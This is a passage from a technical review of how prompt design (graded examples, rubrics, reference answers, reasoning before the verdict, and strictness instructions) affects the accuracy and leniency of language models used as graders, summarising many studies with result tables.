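The examples improved consistency but not accuracy. Without examples, GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer in 50% of cases and the second in 1%. With examples, it favoured the first in 16% and the second in 29%. GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same. The longer prompts made each call four times as expensive, and Zheng and colleagues kept the version without examples for their main experiments.

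Kotonya, Krishnasamy and colleagues (2023), in *Little Giants*, used a 7-billion-parameter model to score news summaries for Eval4NLP 2023, a competition in prompting models to grade text without further training. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which compares how two sets of scores order each pair of items. Their best prompt without an example reached 0.321, compared with 0.269 for their best prompt labelled "one-shot" (with one example).

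That gap is weak evidence against examples. The one-shot prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, contains no graded example and has almost the same wording as a prompt labelled "zero-shot" that scored 0.284. Two other one-shot prompts do contain a graded example, and both scored 0.224. In one of them, the example summary gets 5 out of 5 for every quality, so the prompt doesn't show the model how to grade a weak summary.

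Kotonya and colleagues also tried including an example for every score on the scale and saw no noticeable improvement. Small changes in wording had much larger effects. When the prompt listed the possible scores from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 instead of 10, the correlation fell from 0.31 to −0.02.

### Qwen3 graders on RewardBench

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a more systematic comparison. It tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on RewardBench. Each RewardBench question comes with a better and a worse answer, and the grader picks one, so guessing gives 50%. The four categories of questions are ordinary chat, hard chat (where the difference between the answers is subtle or misleading), safety and reasoning. The grader saw each pair in both orders.

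The baseline prompt contained the question and the two answers. Other prompts added a rubric, a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3, 5 or 7 example pairs, each with the correct choice. "Best-of-n" combined several verdicts, and its cost implies that n was 3. For built-in reasoning, the researchers kept the baseline prompt and switched on Qwen3's reasoning mode.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The average weights the four categories equally, and the last column shows computation relative to the baseline.

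| Model and strategy | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6B** baseline | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 51.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 examples | 63.7 | 47.0 | 55.7 | 51.0 | 54.3 | 4.0 |
| 5 examples | 65.9 | 48.9 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 55.3 | 6.4 |
| 7 examples | 68.2 | 48.4 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 56.4 | 9.1 |
| Rubric | 71.0 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 57.1 | 45.8 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 1.5 |
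| Best-of-n | 68.4 | 46.1 | 48.4 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 3.0 |
| Built-in reasoning | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 | 62.0 | 2.2 |
| **1.7B** baseline | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 examples | 86.9 | 51.0 | 78.4 | 65.1 | 70.4 | 3.7 |
| 5 examples | 87.4 | 51.9 | 79.4 | 65.8 | 71.1 | 5.8 |
| 7 examples | 89.3 | 52.1 | 79.8 | 66.1 | 71.8 | 8.1 |
| Rubric | 87.3 | 49.7 | 84.5 | 63.4 | 71.2 | 1.3 |
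| Reference answer | 91.6 | 49.6 | 67.9 | 74.4 | 70.9 | 1.4 |
| Best-of-n | 88.6 | 45.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 68.1 | 3.0 |
| Built-in reasoning | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 77.9 | 1.8 |
| **4B** baseline | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 examples | 92.0 | 65.5 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 3.7 |
| 5 examples | 93.3 | 68.9 | 91.4 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 5.8 |
| 7 examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
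| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Best-of-n | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Built-in reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Seven examples improved the 4B model's result by 4.5 points and used about 8 times the computation, while built-in reasoning improved it by 10.5 points with less than twice the computation. In all three models, the first three examples produced more than half of the gain from seven.

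Each example adds a lot to the cost because it contains a question and two answers, making it about as long as the item to be graded. A prompt with *k* examples is therefore roughly *k* + 1 times as long as the baseline, so 3, 5 and 7 examples should cost about 4, 6 and 8 times as much, close to the figures in the table. The cost would rise less if the examples were short compared with the rest of the prompt. A grader that uses the same examples every time can also process them once and store the result, but the study's estimate does not include this saving.

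Seven graded examples raised scores by almost the same amount at every model size: 4.4 points for the 0.6B model, 4.2 for the 1.7B model and 4.5 for the 4B model. (On the log-odds scale, where a given gain counts for more near 100%, the 4B model gained most.) Two other strategies clearly helped the larger models more. The rubric raised scores by 0.9, 3.6 and 4.9 points from the smallest model to the largest. The reference answer lowered the smallest model's score by 1.3 points but raised the others' by 3.3 and 6.2.

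Much of the smallest model's gain from examples may come from better formatting. Under the baseline prompt, 3% to 7% of its verdicts were unreadable, depending on the category, and with five or seven examples almost none were. If the study counted unreadable verdicts as wrong and half of them would otherwise have been right, better formatting would explain about 2.6 of the 4.4 points. It can't explain the ten-point gain on safety, where fewer than 3% of verdicts had been unreadable. The rubric made formatting worse, leaving up to 16% of verdicts unreadable. The larger models rarely produced unreadable verdicts, so their gains must have come from better choices.

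On safety, the rubric beat every other strategy, including built-in reasoning, for the 1.7B and 4B models. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to its precise criteria for a good refusal. However, they wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, and several of the safety rubrics state that the correct response is to refuse. In ordinary use, a grader would have to judge whether a request was dangerous, so the rubric's advantage would probably be smaller. Even with these rubrics, the 0.6B model did worse on safety than with the baseline prompt.

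Built-in reasoning helped most on the reasoning category and, for the two larger models, on hard chat. It also made the 4B model's verdicts more consistent. The share that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the two answers was 91% with reasoning and 83% without it. When they padded the worse answer with extra words, consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without it. On a sample of a multilingual version of RewardBench, reasoning raised the 4B model's average accuracy by 8.9 points.

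### Human-scored examples in a business test

Takahashi, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o to mark 117 short explanations. Adults with work experience had read a marketing case with three planted errors and explained what was wrong with each. Business-school instructors marked the explanations as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o marked each one nine times, and the majority verdict was used as its final mark. The table shows its accuracy with the scoring criteria alone and with human-scored examples added.

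| Question | Explanations | Criteria only | With scored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 52 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 43 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

These gains probably don't show better grading. The prompt included every explanation from participants who had located the error, along with its mark. These appear to be the same explanations that GPT-4o then graded, since the study describes no separate test set. If so, the model could copy nearly every mark from its prompt. The instructors were unanimous on only 86% to 92% of the explanations, so near-perfect agreement on new ones would be surprising.

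The results without examples show why examples might help. On the second question, only 42% of the explanations that GPT-4o passed deserved to pass. Participants had to notice that the case used a characteristic of the customer where it needed a characteristic of the product. One wrote that people who want to lose weight need something effective and that time is irrelevant. The instructors failed this answer because it didn't mention the confusion between customer and product, but GPT-4o read that point into it and passed it.

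### A comparison across 20 datasets

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Their test takes three human labels for each item and replaces one with the model's label. The model passes if agreement among the three labels doesn't fall by more than a small margin.

Adding graded examples to the prompt did not raise the overall pass rate, which was 35.3% with examples and 37.3% without, across 201 combinations of model and dataset. Of the 13 models for which the paper reports separate results, only Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on more datasets with examples (16 of 20, up from 13). Seven models passed on the same number, including both Llama models and the smallest Gemma, and five passed on fewer. Using more examples helped on some datasets but not consistently.

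A pass/fail test can miss small improvements, especially in weak models that remain far below the threshold. Still, the only clear gain was in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already passed most often without examples.

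## Reasoning before the score

Unlike a rubric or a graded example, a request for reasoning gives the model no information about the grading standard, so any gain must come from what the model works out as it writes. Reasoning should therefore help a great deal in grading a long proof with a mistake partway through, and hardly at all in grading a one-word answer. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because researchers use "chain-of-thought" for four different practices.

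### Four practices with one name

*Free reasoning* means prompting the grader to think step by step before giving a verdict, without specifying what to examine. For the pupil who wrote "Because ice is lighter than water", the reasoning might cover density, or it might discuss the pupil's style at length.

A prompt with *prescribed steps* specifies what the grader examines and in what order, for example density and then expansion, before it gives the score. G-EVAL uses such steps, although its grader wrote nothing under them. Other prompts make the grader record a finding for each step, a method researchers often call structured chain-of-thought.

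An *explanation after the verdict* justifies a grade that the model has already given. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a prompt in which the grader first fills in a field for whether the answer meets a criterion, and then a field for a brief justification. The prompt is otherwise the same as one with the usual order, in which the justification comes first.

*Built-in reasoning* comes from training, and the model does it with or without an instruction in the prompt. Users can switch it off in some models and limit its length in others. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 10.5 points in Jayarao and colleagues' RewardBench test.

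The order of reasoning and verdict matters because a model can use only what it has already written. With *x* for the prompt, *r* for the reasoning and *v* for the verdict, the two orders are

reasoning first: P(r, v | x) = P(r | x) × P(v | x, r)

verdict first: P(v, r | x) = P(v | x) × P(r | x, v).

In the second line, the probability of the verdict doesn't contain *r*, so an explanation that comes later can't correct a wrong verdict. The model will usually write a plausible defence of it. Asking for an explanation may still shift the verdict a little, because the request changes *x*. The order of the two fields matters less for a model with built-in reasoning, because it reasons before filling in either.

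Explanations written to fit a grade can be useful in a second call. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model defend each of the eight possible grades for a proof, from 0 to 7. The same model then rated how fair each grade seemed given its defence. An algorithm for repeated choices under uncertainty allocated 16 rounds of rating, favouring grades that had scored well or had been rated only a few times. This method's quadratic-weighted kappa was 26.4% higher than that of ProofGrader, an earlier system, and its error was 14% lower, but it needs roughly two dozen model calls per proof.

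### From probabilities to a score

If P(s) is the probability that a grader gives to the score *s*, the expected score on a scale from 1 to 5 is

E = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5).

Suppose a grader assigns these probabilities to two essays:

| | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.73 |
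| Essay B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.28 |

The printed scores tie at 4, but the expected score is higher for essay B because the grader's probability is split between 4 and 5 for B and between 3 and 4 for A. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the information lost by keeping only the printed score as a main reason why a grader's separate scores contradict its side-by-side choices.

A single sampled score also depends partly on chance. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 graders rate each response ten times. At least one rating in five differed from the grader's most frequent score for that response. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, with many ties. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%.

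A 2025 study of judgment distributions found that the mean of the distribution agreed better with the reference judgments than its most likely score did in 92 of 120 cases. The mean had the advantage for single scores, choices between two answers and longer lists. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually beat the single printed score.

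The expected score helps least with yes/no verdicts. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the expected score is the probability of "yes", and a cut-off at 0.5 gives the same verdict as the printed word. For these verdicts, the probabilities are useful only for ranking answers or moving the cut-off. Some providers don't reveal the probabilities. Users can then estimate the expected score by averaging several sampled scores, but they have to pay for each sample.

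### How reasoning narrows the distribution

The judgment-distribution study also found that, when the mean served as the score, graders did better without chain-of-thought in 30 of 40 cases. The proposed cause is that reasoning narrows the distribution of possible scores. Once a grader has written that an essay is competent but short of evidence and therefore deserves a 4, the next token is almost certain to be 4.

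If the grader reasons about the two essays first, the probabilities might become:

| | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 4 | 3.98 |
| Essay B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 4 | 4.02 |

The gap between the essays has shrunk from 0.55 points to 0.04, small enough that a trivial change in wording could reverse it. The expected score is now hardly more informative than the printed one.

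The grader's uncertainty has not disappeared, however. It has moved into the choice of what to write. The probability of a score *s* is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

P(s | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(s | x, r), summed over every possible r.

A single run gives only one term of that sum. On another run, the grader's reasoning might focus on the missing evidence and end in a score of 3. Averaging the scores from several runs would recover much of the spread, but would take several times the compute. The study's result is therefore a good reason not to take probabilities from a single piece of reasoning, but a weaker reason to avoid reasoning altogether. The 40 cases also overlap in their models and tests, so they provide less evidence than 40 separate experiments would.

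### Grading competition mathematics

Reasoning should help with grading proofs if it helps anywhere, because the grader has to follow a long argument, find the first real gap and decide how much of the rest is still valid. People find this difficult too. Ospanov and colleagues had two annotators grade 48 flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad on the usual scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

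Two studies from 2026 compared prompts for this kind of grading. *Rethinking LLM Judges* tested five models on two sets of human-graded solutions, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Free reasoning often made the scores less consistent and had no significant effect on their agreement with the human grades. Structured reasoning did better, and agreement was often higher than when the same models gave no written reasoning. The pattern was strongest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1. Those models already reason at length, so the structure probably helped by directing their attention to the right things rather than by making them reason more.

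The loss of consistency may occur because each run of free reasoning can take a different route through the proof. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that deeper thinking could make graders more consistent on its harder questions, as could explicit rubrics.

The most dependable strategy in *Rethinking LLM Judges* was *comparative prompting*, in which the grader compares the student's solution with a reference answer in a single call. It ranked among the top three strategies for correlation with human grades on all five models and came first on three, but it requires someone to supply the reference answer. Simpler methods did better than more elaborate ones such as debate between several graders, G-EVAL, and Chain-of-Verification, in which the model drafts a judgement, writes questions to check it and revises the draft. The success of comparative prompting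 fits a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that giving GPT-4 a reference answer prevented more grading failures than having it solve the problem first.

*Mixture of Graders* compared 13 strategies on the same two benchmarks, so it is not independent confirmation. Comparative prompting was again the best single default on average, but in hindsight some other strategy was best for 76% of problems.

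Chance alone could produce that figure, so it isn't strong evidence for choosing the prompt problem by problem. If all 13 strategies were equally good and made random errors, the default would do best on only about one problem in 13, and some other strategy would do best on the remaining 92%. A better test is whether anyone can pick the right strategy in advance. The researchers trained a small language model as a router to do this, using the scores from every strategy and the human grades. The trained router chose a strategy using only the problem and its reference solution. With this router, every open-weight grader had a lower squared error on Putnam-AXIOM-Grading than with the best fixed strategy, by up to 27.8%. A router trained on solutions by a Qwen model also beat the best default on solutions by a Mistral model. Some of the variation between problems in which strategy works best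 is therefore predictable.

### Ten tokens or 8,192

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured the effect of reasoning on grading by 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each grader received a question, the correct answer and a solution written by Qwen2.5-32B or Llama 3.1 8B, and had to call the solution correct or incorrect. Llama 3.1 8B was also a grader, so it judged its own solutions too. Each grader had 10 tokens in one condition, enough for a one-word verdict, and 8,192 tokens in the other, where it reasoned before giving its verdict. Each grader gave 64,824 verdicts per condition.

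The table covers two of the three domains. The mathematics sets are GSM8K, GSM-Plus and MATH. The general sets are HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Each accuracy is a percentage averaged over the domain's three sets with equal weight, and gains are in percentage points.

| Grader | Maths, 10 tokens | Gain from reasoning | General, 10 tokens | Gain from reasoning |
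|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6 | +11.1 | 62.6 | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | +29.0 | 47.2 | +16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.3 | +10.9 | 62.1 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3 | +2.5 | 80.9 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6 | +3.7 | 79.6 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.5 | −8.5 | 58.6 | +7.9 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 95.6 | −0.5 | 83.4 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6 | −2.6 | 74.8 | +11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9 | −1.5 | 58.7 | +21.8 |
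| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | −2.2 | 83.4 | −7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | −2.1 | 86.4 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 95.9 | −2.6 | 86.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4 | −2.6 | 85.8 | +0.9 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in mathematics for eight of the 13 graders and raised it on the general tasks for eight. Laddha and colleagues conclude that the structure of the task, not the grader's ability, determines whether reasoning helps or hurts. The results for individual graders only partly support this, because just four lost accuracy in mathematics and gained it on the general tasks: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. The four smallest graders gained in both domains. Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini lost in both, and Llama 3.2 3B gained in mathematics but lost on the general tasks.

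A grader's accuracy without reasoning predicts the effect of reasoning better than its size does. In mathematics, all five graders that started below 90% became more accurate, and all eight that started above 90% became less accurate. On the general tasks, the six that started below 75% gained between 6.6 and 21.8 points, while the changes for the other seven ranged from −7.9 to +3.0. Qwen2.5-7B was strong in one domain and weak in the other, and reasoning helped it only in the weak one.

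Some of the losses in mathematics may not be mistakes by the grader. A program labelled each solution by checking its final answer, and the ten-token prompt told the grader to look only at that answer. A grader that reasons through the solution may fail it for a faulty step even though the answer is right, which would count as an error. The ten-token and longer-budget conditions also differ in other ways. For the Qwen3 models, the longer budget switched on built-in reasoning with random sampling, whereas the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models in the table wrote ordinary chain-of-thought without sampling.

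The gains on general tasks are not fully explained either. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande. Laddha and colleagues suggest that ten tokens are too few to work out what a pronoun refers to, but the grader already had the correct answer and only needed to check whether the solution matched it. Perhaps the extra tokens helped it find the conclusion in a rambling solution.

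The labels may also limit the results. On HellaSwag, the best scores of six graders with 4 to 14 billion parameters all fell between 79.4% and 79.7%. Such different models are unlikely to level off at the same point by chance, so the program may have mislabelled many of the remaining solutions.

For scores on a scale, the study's evidence on reasoning first is mixed. Phi-4-Reasoning is a version of Phi-4 trained to reason before every answer. On news summaries, its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, slightly below Phi-4's 0.52. On MT-Bench conversations, its correlation was 0.57 and Phi-4's was 0.21, but the reference scores there came from two much larger models, not from people. The reasoning version's lead may be partly because reasoning models grade alike.

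### Five graders given the same two prompts

Larger commercial graders also differ in how they respond to a request for reasoning. Soumik (2026) compared ways of reducing bias in graders that choose between two answers. (The study shares the title *Judging the Judges* with an unrelated trivia study by Thakur and colleagues.) The chain-of-thought prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The rubric prompt required scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and a verdict that did not have to follow from the scores.

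The tests used 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, where the worse answer has some superficial appeal. The table shows the percentage agreement with the human labels under the baseline prompt and the gain from each strategy in percentage points.

| Grader | MT-Bench baseline | Chain-of-thought | Rubric | LLMBar baseline | Chain-of-thought | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
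| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | +7.2 | +2.0 | 74.0 | +13.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | +0.4 | −1.0 | 73.4 | +3.0 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | +1.0 | +2.2 | 66.5 | +4.0 | −8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | 80.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 clearly gained from chain-of-thought. The paper contradicts itself on whether the model's MT-Bench gain remains significant after correction for testing 20 combinations of model and strategy, but by the paper's own figures it does. The p-value of 0.0009 is the third smallest of the 20, and the Holm-Bonferroni correction used in the paper requires the third smallest to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. The smaller gains in the MT-Bench columns are inconclusive because 400 pairs can reliably reveal only differences of about 4 to 5 points or more.

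The baseline prompt already asked for reasoning along with the verdict, so the comparison measures the effect of requiring a more thorough analysis before the verdict. It may understate the difference between reasoning and no reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers even when not asked to, which could explain why the request hardly changed its results.

The rubric's only large effect was to reduce Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 8 points, a loss that was no longer significant after the correction. A polished but wrong answer can still be clear and complete, so a rubric built on such general qualities may have made Llama more likely to favor it.

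Soumik also tried a prompt that combined the rubric with chain-of-thought, ran it with the answers in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts disagreed. On MT-Bench, this raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 and Llama's by 4.5. On LLMBar, Llama lost 13 points and GPT-4o lost 8. Running both orders without the longer prompt also reduced these two models' agreement on LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong because every pair has a better answer. The tie rule therefore probably caused much of the loss.

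Chain-of-thought reduced the graders' preference for formatted text. Soumik showed them pairs with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists, and measured the preference as the share of choices for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. With chain-of-thought, this difference fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini's agreement with people barely changed.

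### Verdicts that need several checks

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched built-in reasoning on and off in three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks of paired answers. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, and led to small gains or losses on questions about safety and knowledge. The mathematics result looks like the reverse of what Laddha and colleagues found, but their graders were given the correct answer and had little to do beyond matching it. Zhang and colleagues supplied only two solutions, so the grader had to work out which one was wrong.

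The number of checks a verdict requires is a better guide than the subject to whether written reasoning will help. Reasoning should help when the grader has to establish several intermediate results and use them together, as with a proof that has no reference solution or a program that must handle several cases. Without written reasoning, the model has to settle all of that in a single token. Reasoning should add little when one comparison is enough or the better answer is obvious.

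Reasoning before the score can also lead a grader to the wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and found some in which the reasoning grader widened the scope of the question, brought in irrelevant considerations and abandoned the right verdict. Prescribing the steps is a sensible remedy because it limits what the grader may consider. The results on competition mathematics support this approach, but it works only if whoever writes the steps knows what to check.

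Training gives similar results. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models to reason before scoring two answers. The 7-billion-parameter version's advantage over a model of the same size trained on graded examples was larger in categories where more items needed reasoning, though there were only five categories. Adding a small reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens did not improve the grader. Its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms) fell from 75.1 to 71.3, and its rate of agreement with people stayed at 78.3%.

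More reasoning does help with some long tasks. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), graders judged the individual steps of AI agents operating a computer, and they generally did better with more reasoning effort. Some did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a small budget cut them off before they reached a conclusion. With more effort, two of the models usually got worse at judging whether the agent's next subgoal was feasible. The longer these two reasoned, the more often they overestimated what the agent could do.

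## Prompts that change how strict the grader is

A grader that passes too many bad answers may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, or it may tell them apart well but pass the doubtful ones anyway. A new prompt can improve the grader's ability to tell good answers from bad ones, or it can change only the threshold for passing. Either change can raise accuracy, but a change in threshold alone can lower accuracy on another set of answers.

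### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates how strict a grader is from how well it tells good answers from bad ones. Suppose the grader's evidence about each answer is a single number, and it passes every answer whose number is above a *threshold*. A higher threshold makes the grader stricter. Good answers have higher numbers than bad ones on average, but the two groups overlap. *Discrimination* is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations.

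Both can be calculated from the grader's hit rate, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of bad answers it passes.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.93) is about 1.5. A d′ of 0 means the grader is guessing, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. The grader is lenient if c is negative and strict if it is positive. The formulas assume that both groups follow normal curves of equal width. They can't be used when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies the formulas to models' refusals, uses a standard correction that keeps the rates slightly away from 0 and 1.

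The table shows one grader at three thresholds, with d′ fixed at 1.5.

| c | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy if 90% of answers are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 93% | 50% | 72% | 89% |
| 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 7% | 72% | 54% |

Making the grader stricter by moving c from −0.75 to 0 raises balanced accuracy from about 72% to 77%, even though the grader is no better at telling good answers from bad ones. If nine answers in ten are good, the same change lowers plain accuracy from 89% to 77%.

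A grader can rank items well but still label them badly if its threshold is in the wrong place. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had four commercial models judge whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. None recognised more than 16% of the AI messages. But the models also rated their confidence, and Claude Opus 4.6's ratings ranked a random AI message above a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. A different threshold would have made it a fairly good detector. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings got the order right only 20% to 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so no threshold would have made it a good detector.

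### Strict roles, earlier conversation and stricter policies

When a grader gives scores instead of verdicts, a change in strictness moves the average score but leaves the ranking much the same. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, told six models to assume that an essay had flaws and to give high scores only on clear evidence. On 600 Korean essays, the average score fell from 3.35 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, while the human average was 3.49. The root mean squared error against human scores rose from 0.64 to 0.97, but the rank correlation with them barely changed, from 0.504 to 0.499. When the strict grader discussed each essay with a lenient one, their joint average was still only 2.90.

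A grader's strictness can also change without any instruction to change it. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open models check mathematical solutions, in some runs after the model had checked and repaired a different solution earlier in the conversation. In all 15 combinations of model and wording, the models wrongly flagged fewer correct solutions after this episode than after an unrelated conversation of the same length, with reductions of 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. Compared with no earlier conversation, the threshold became more lenient in all 15 combinations, significantly so in 13, while d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes correct from incorrect solutions, did not change significantly in any. Discrimination may still have improved a little, because the test for d′ was only half as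 sensitive and 13 of the 15 estimated changes were positive.

The extra leniency helped here because the models had been too strict. Ministral 3 14B had flagged 69% of the correct solutions, and in a hand check of 50 of these flags, 41 were plainly wrong.

The effect of direct instructions varied by model. Telling the grader to be as lenient as possible reduced wrongful flags by 13.9 points for Ministral, 4.1 for Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, though the last reduction was statistically uncertain. Lenient or strict instructions had little effect on two Gemma 4 models. Peng and colleagues also wrote strict and flexible prompts for RuVerBench.

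Sometimes a stricter verdict is correct because the standard has changed. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave four models a strict and a lenient version of the same safety policy, for example with "any violation" replaced by "clear and significant violations". Switching from the strict version to the lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts on AI agents' behaviour, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as it should have. But rewording the policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes from rerunning the same prompt.

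### Ten reasoning models and three levels of detail

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested whether prompt detail affects a grader's accuracy or strictness. Ten reasoning models graded 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects. Each grader received the question, Gemini's answer and the verified correct answer, and returned "true" or "false". The base prompt gave a minimal instruction. The short prompt added more guidance and four examples, and the long one added principles, a procedure and more examples. Each model used each prompt at low and medium reasoning effort, for 60 graders in all.

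The study defines *leniency* as the share of a grader's errors that are wrongful passes. Unlike c, leniency describes the mix of errors rather than how many answers pass. A grader whose only error is a wrongful pass has a leniency of 100%.

The table covers about 12,000 verdicts per prompt. The numbers of wrongful passes and fails follow from the study's error counts and leniency figures.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Errors | Wrongful passes | Wrongful fails | Leniency |
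|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 406 | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 96.8% | 386 | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 475 | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Accuracy stayed close to its overall average of 96.5%, while leniency fell by 28.9 percentage points. Most of that fall came from new errors, as the long prompt prevented 81 wrongful passes but added 150 wrongful fails. If half of Gemini's answers were correct, the threshold (c) would rise from about −0.32 to −0.02, and discrimination (d′) would fall from about 3.8 to 3.5. Other plausible proportions give similar changes. The long prompt therefore raised the threshold and probably made discrimination slightly worse.

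Some of the wrongful fails may reflect a different standard, because the long prompt told graders to check the reasoning as well as the final answer and to fail an answer for one critical error. About 125 of the 150 additional wrongful fails were on answers where at least 90% of the graders, but not all, agreed. For those answers, the majority verdict served as the true label. On the 47 most disputed answers, which the researchers settled by hand, the long prompt raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.3%.

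The effect also varied greatly between models.

| Grader | Errors, base | Errors, long | Leniency, base | Leniency, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76 | 63 | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 48 | 42 | 89.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 36 | 38 | 83.3% | 44.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 29 | 82.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 | 76 | 82.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 36 | 81.6% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46 | 40 | 73.9% | 75.0% |
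| GPT-5.6 Terra | 31 | 78 | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48 | 44 | 66.7% | 40.9% |
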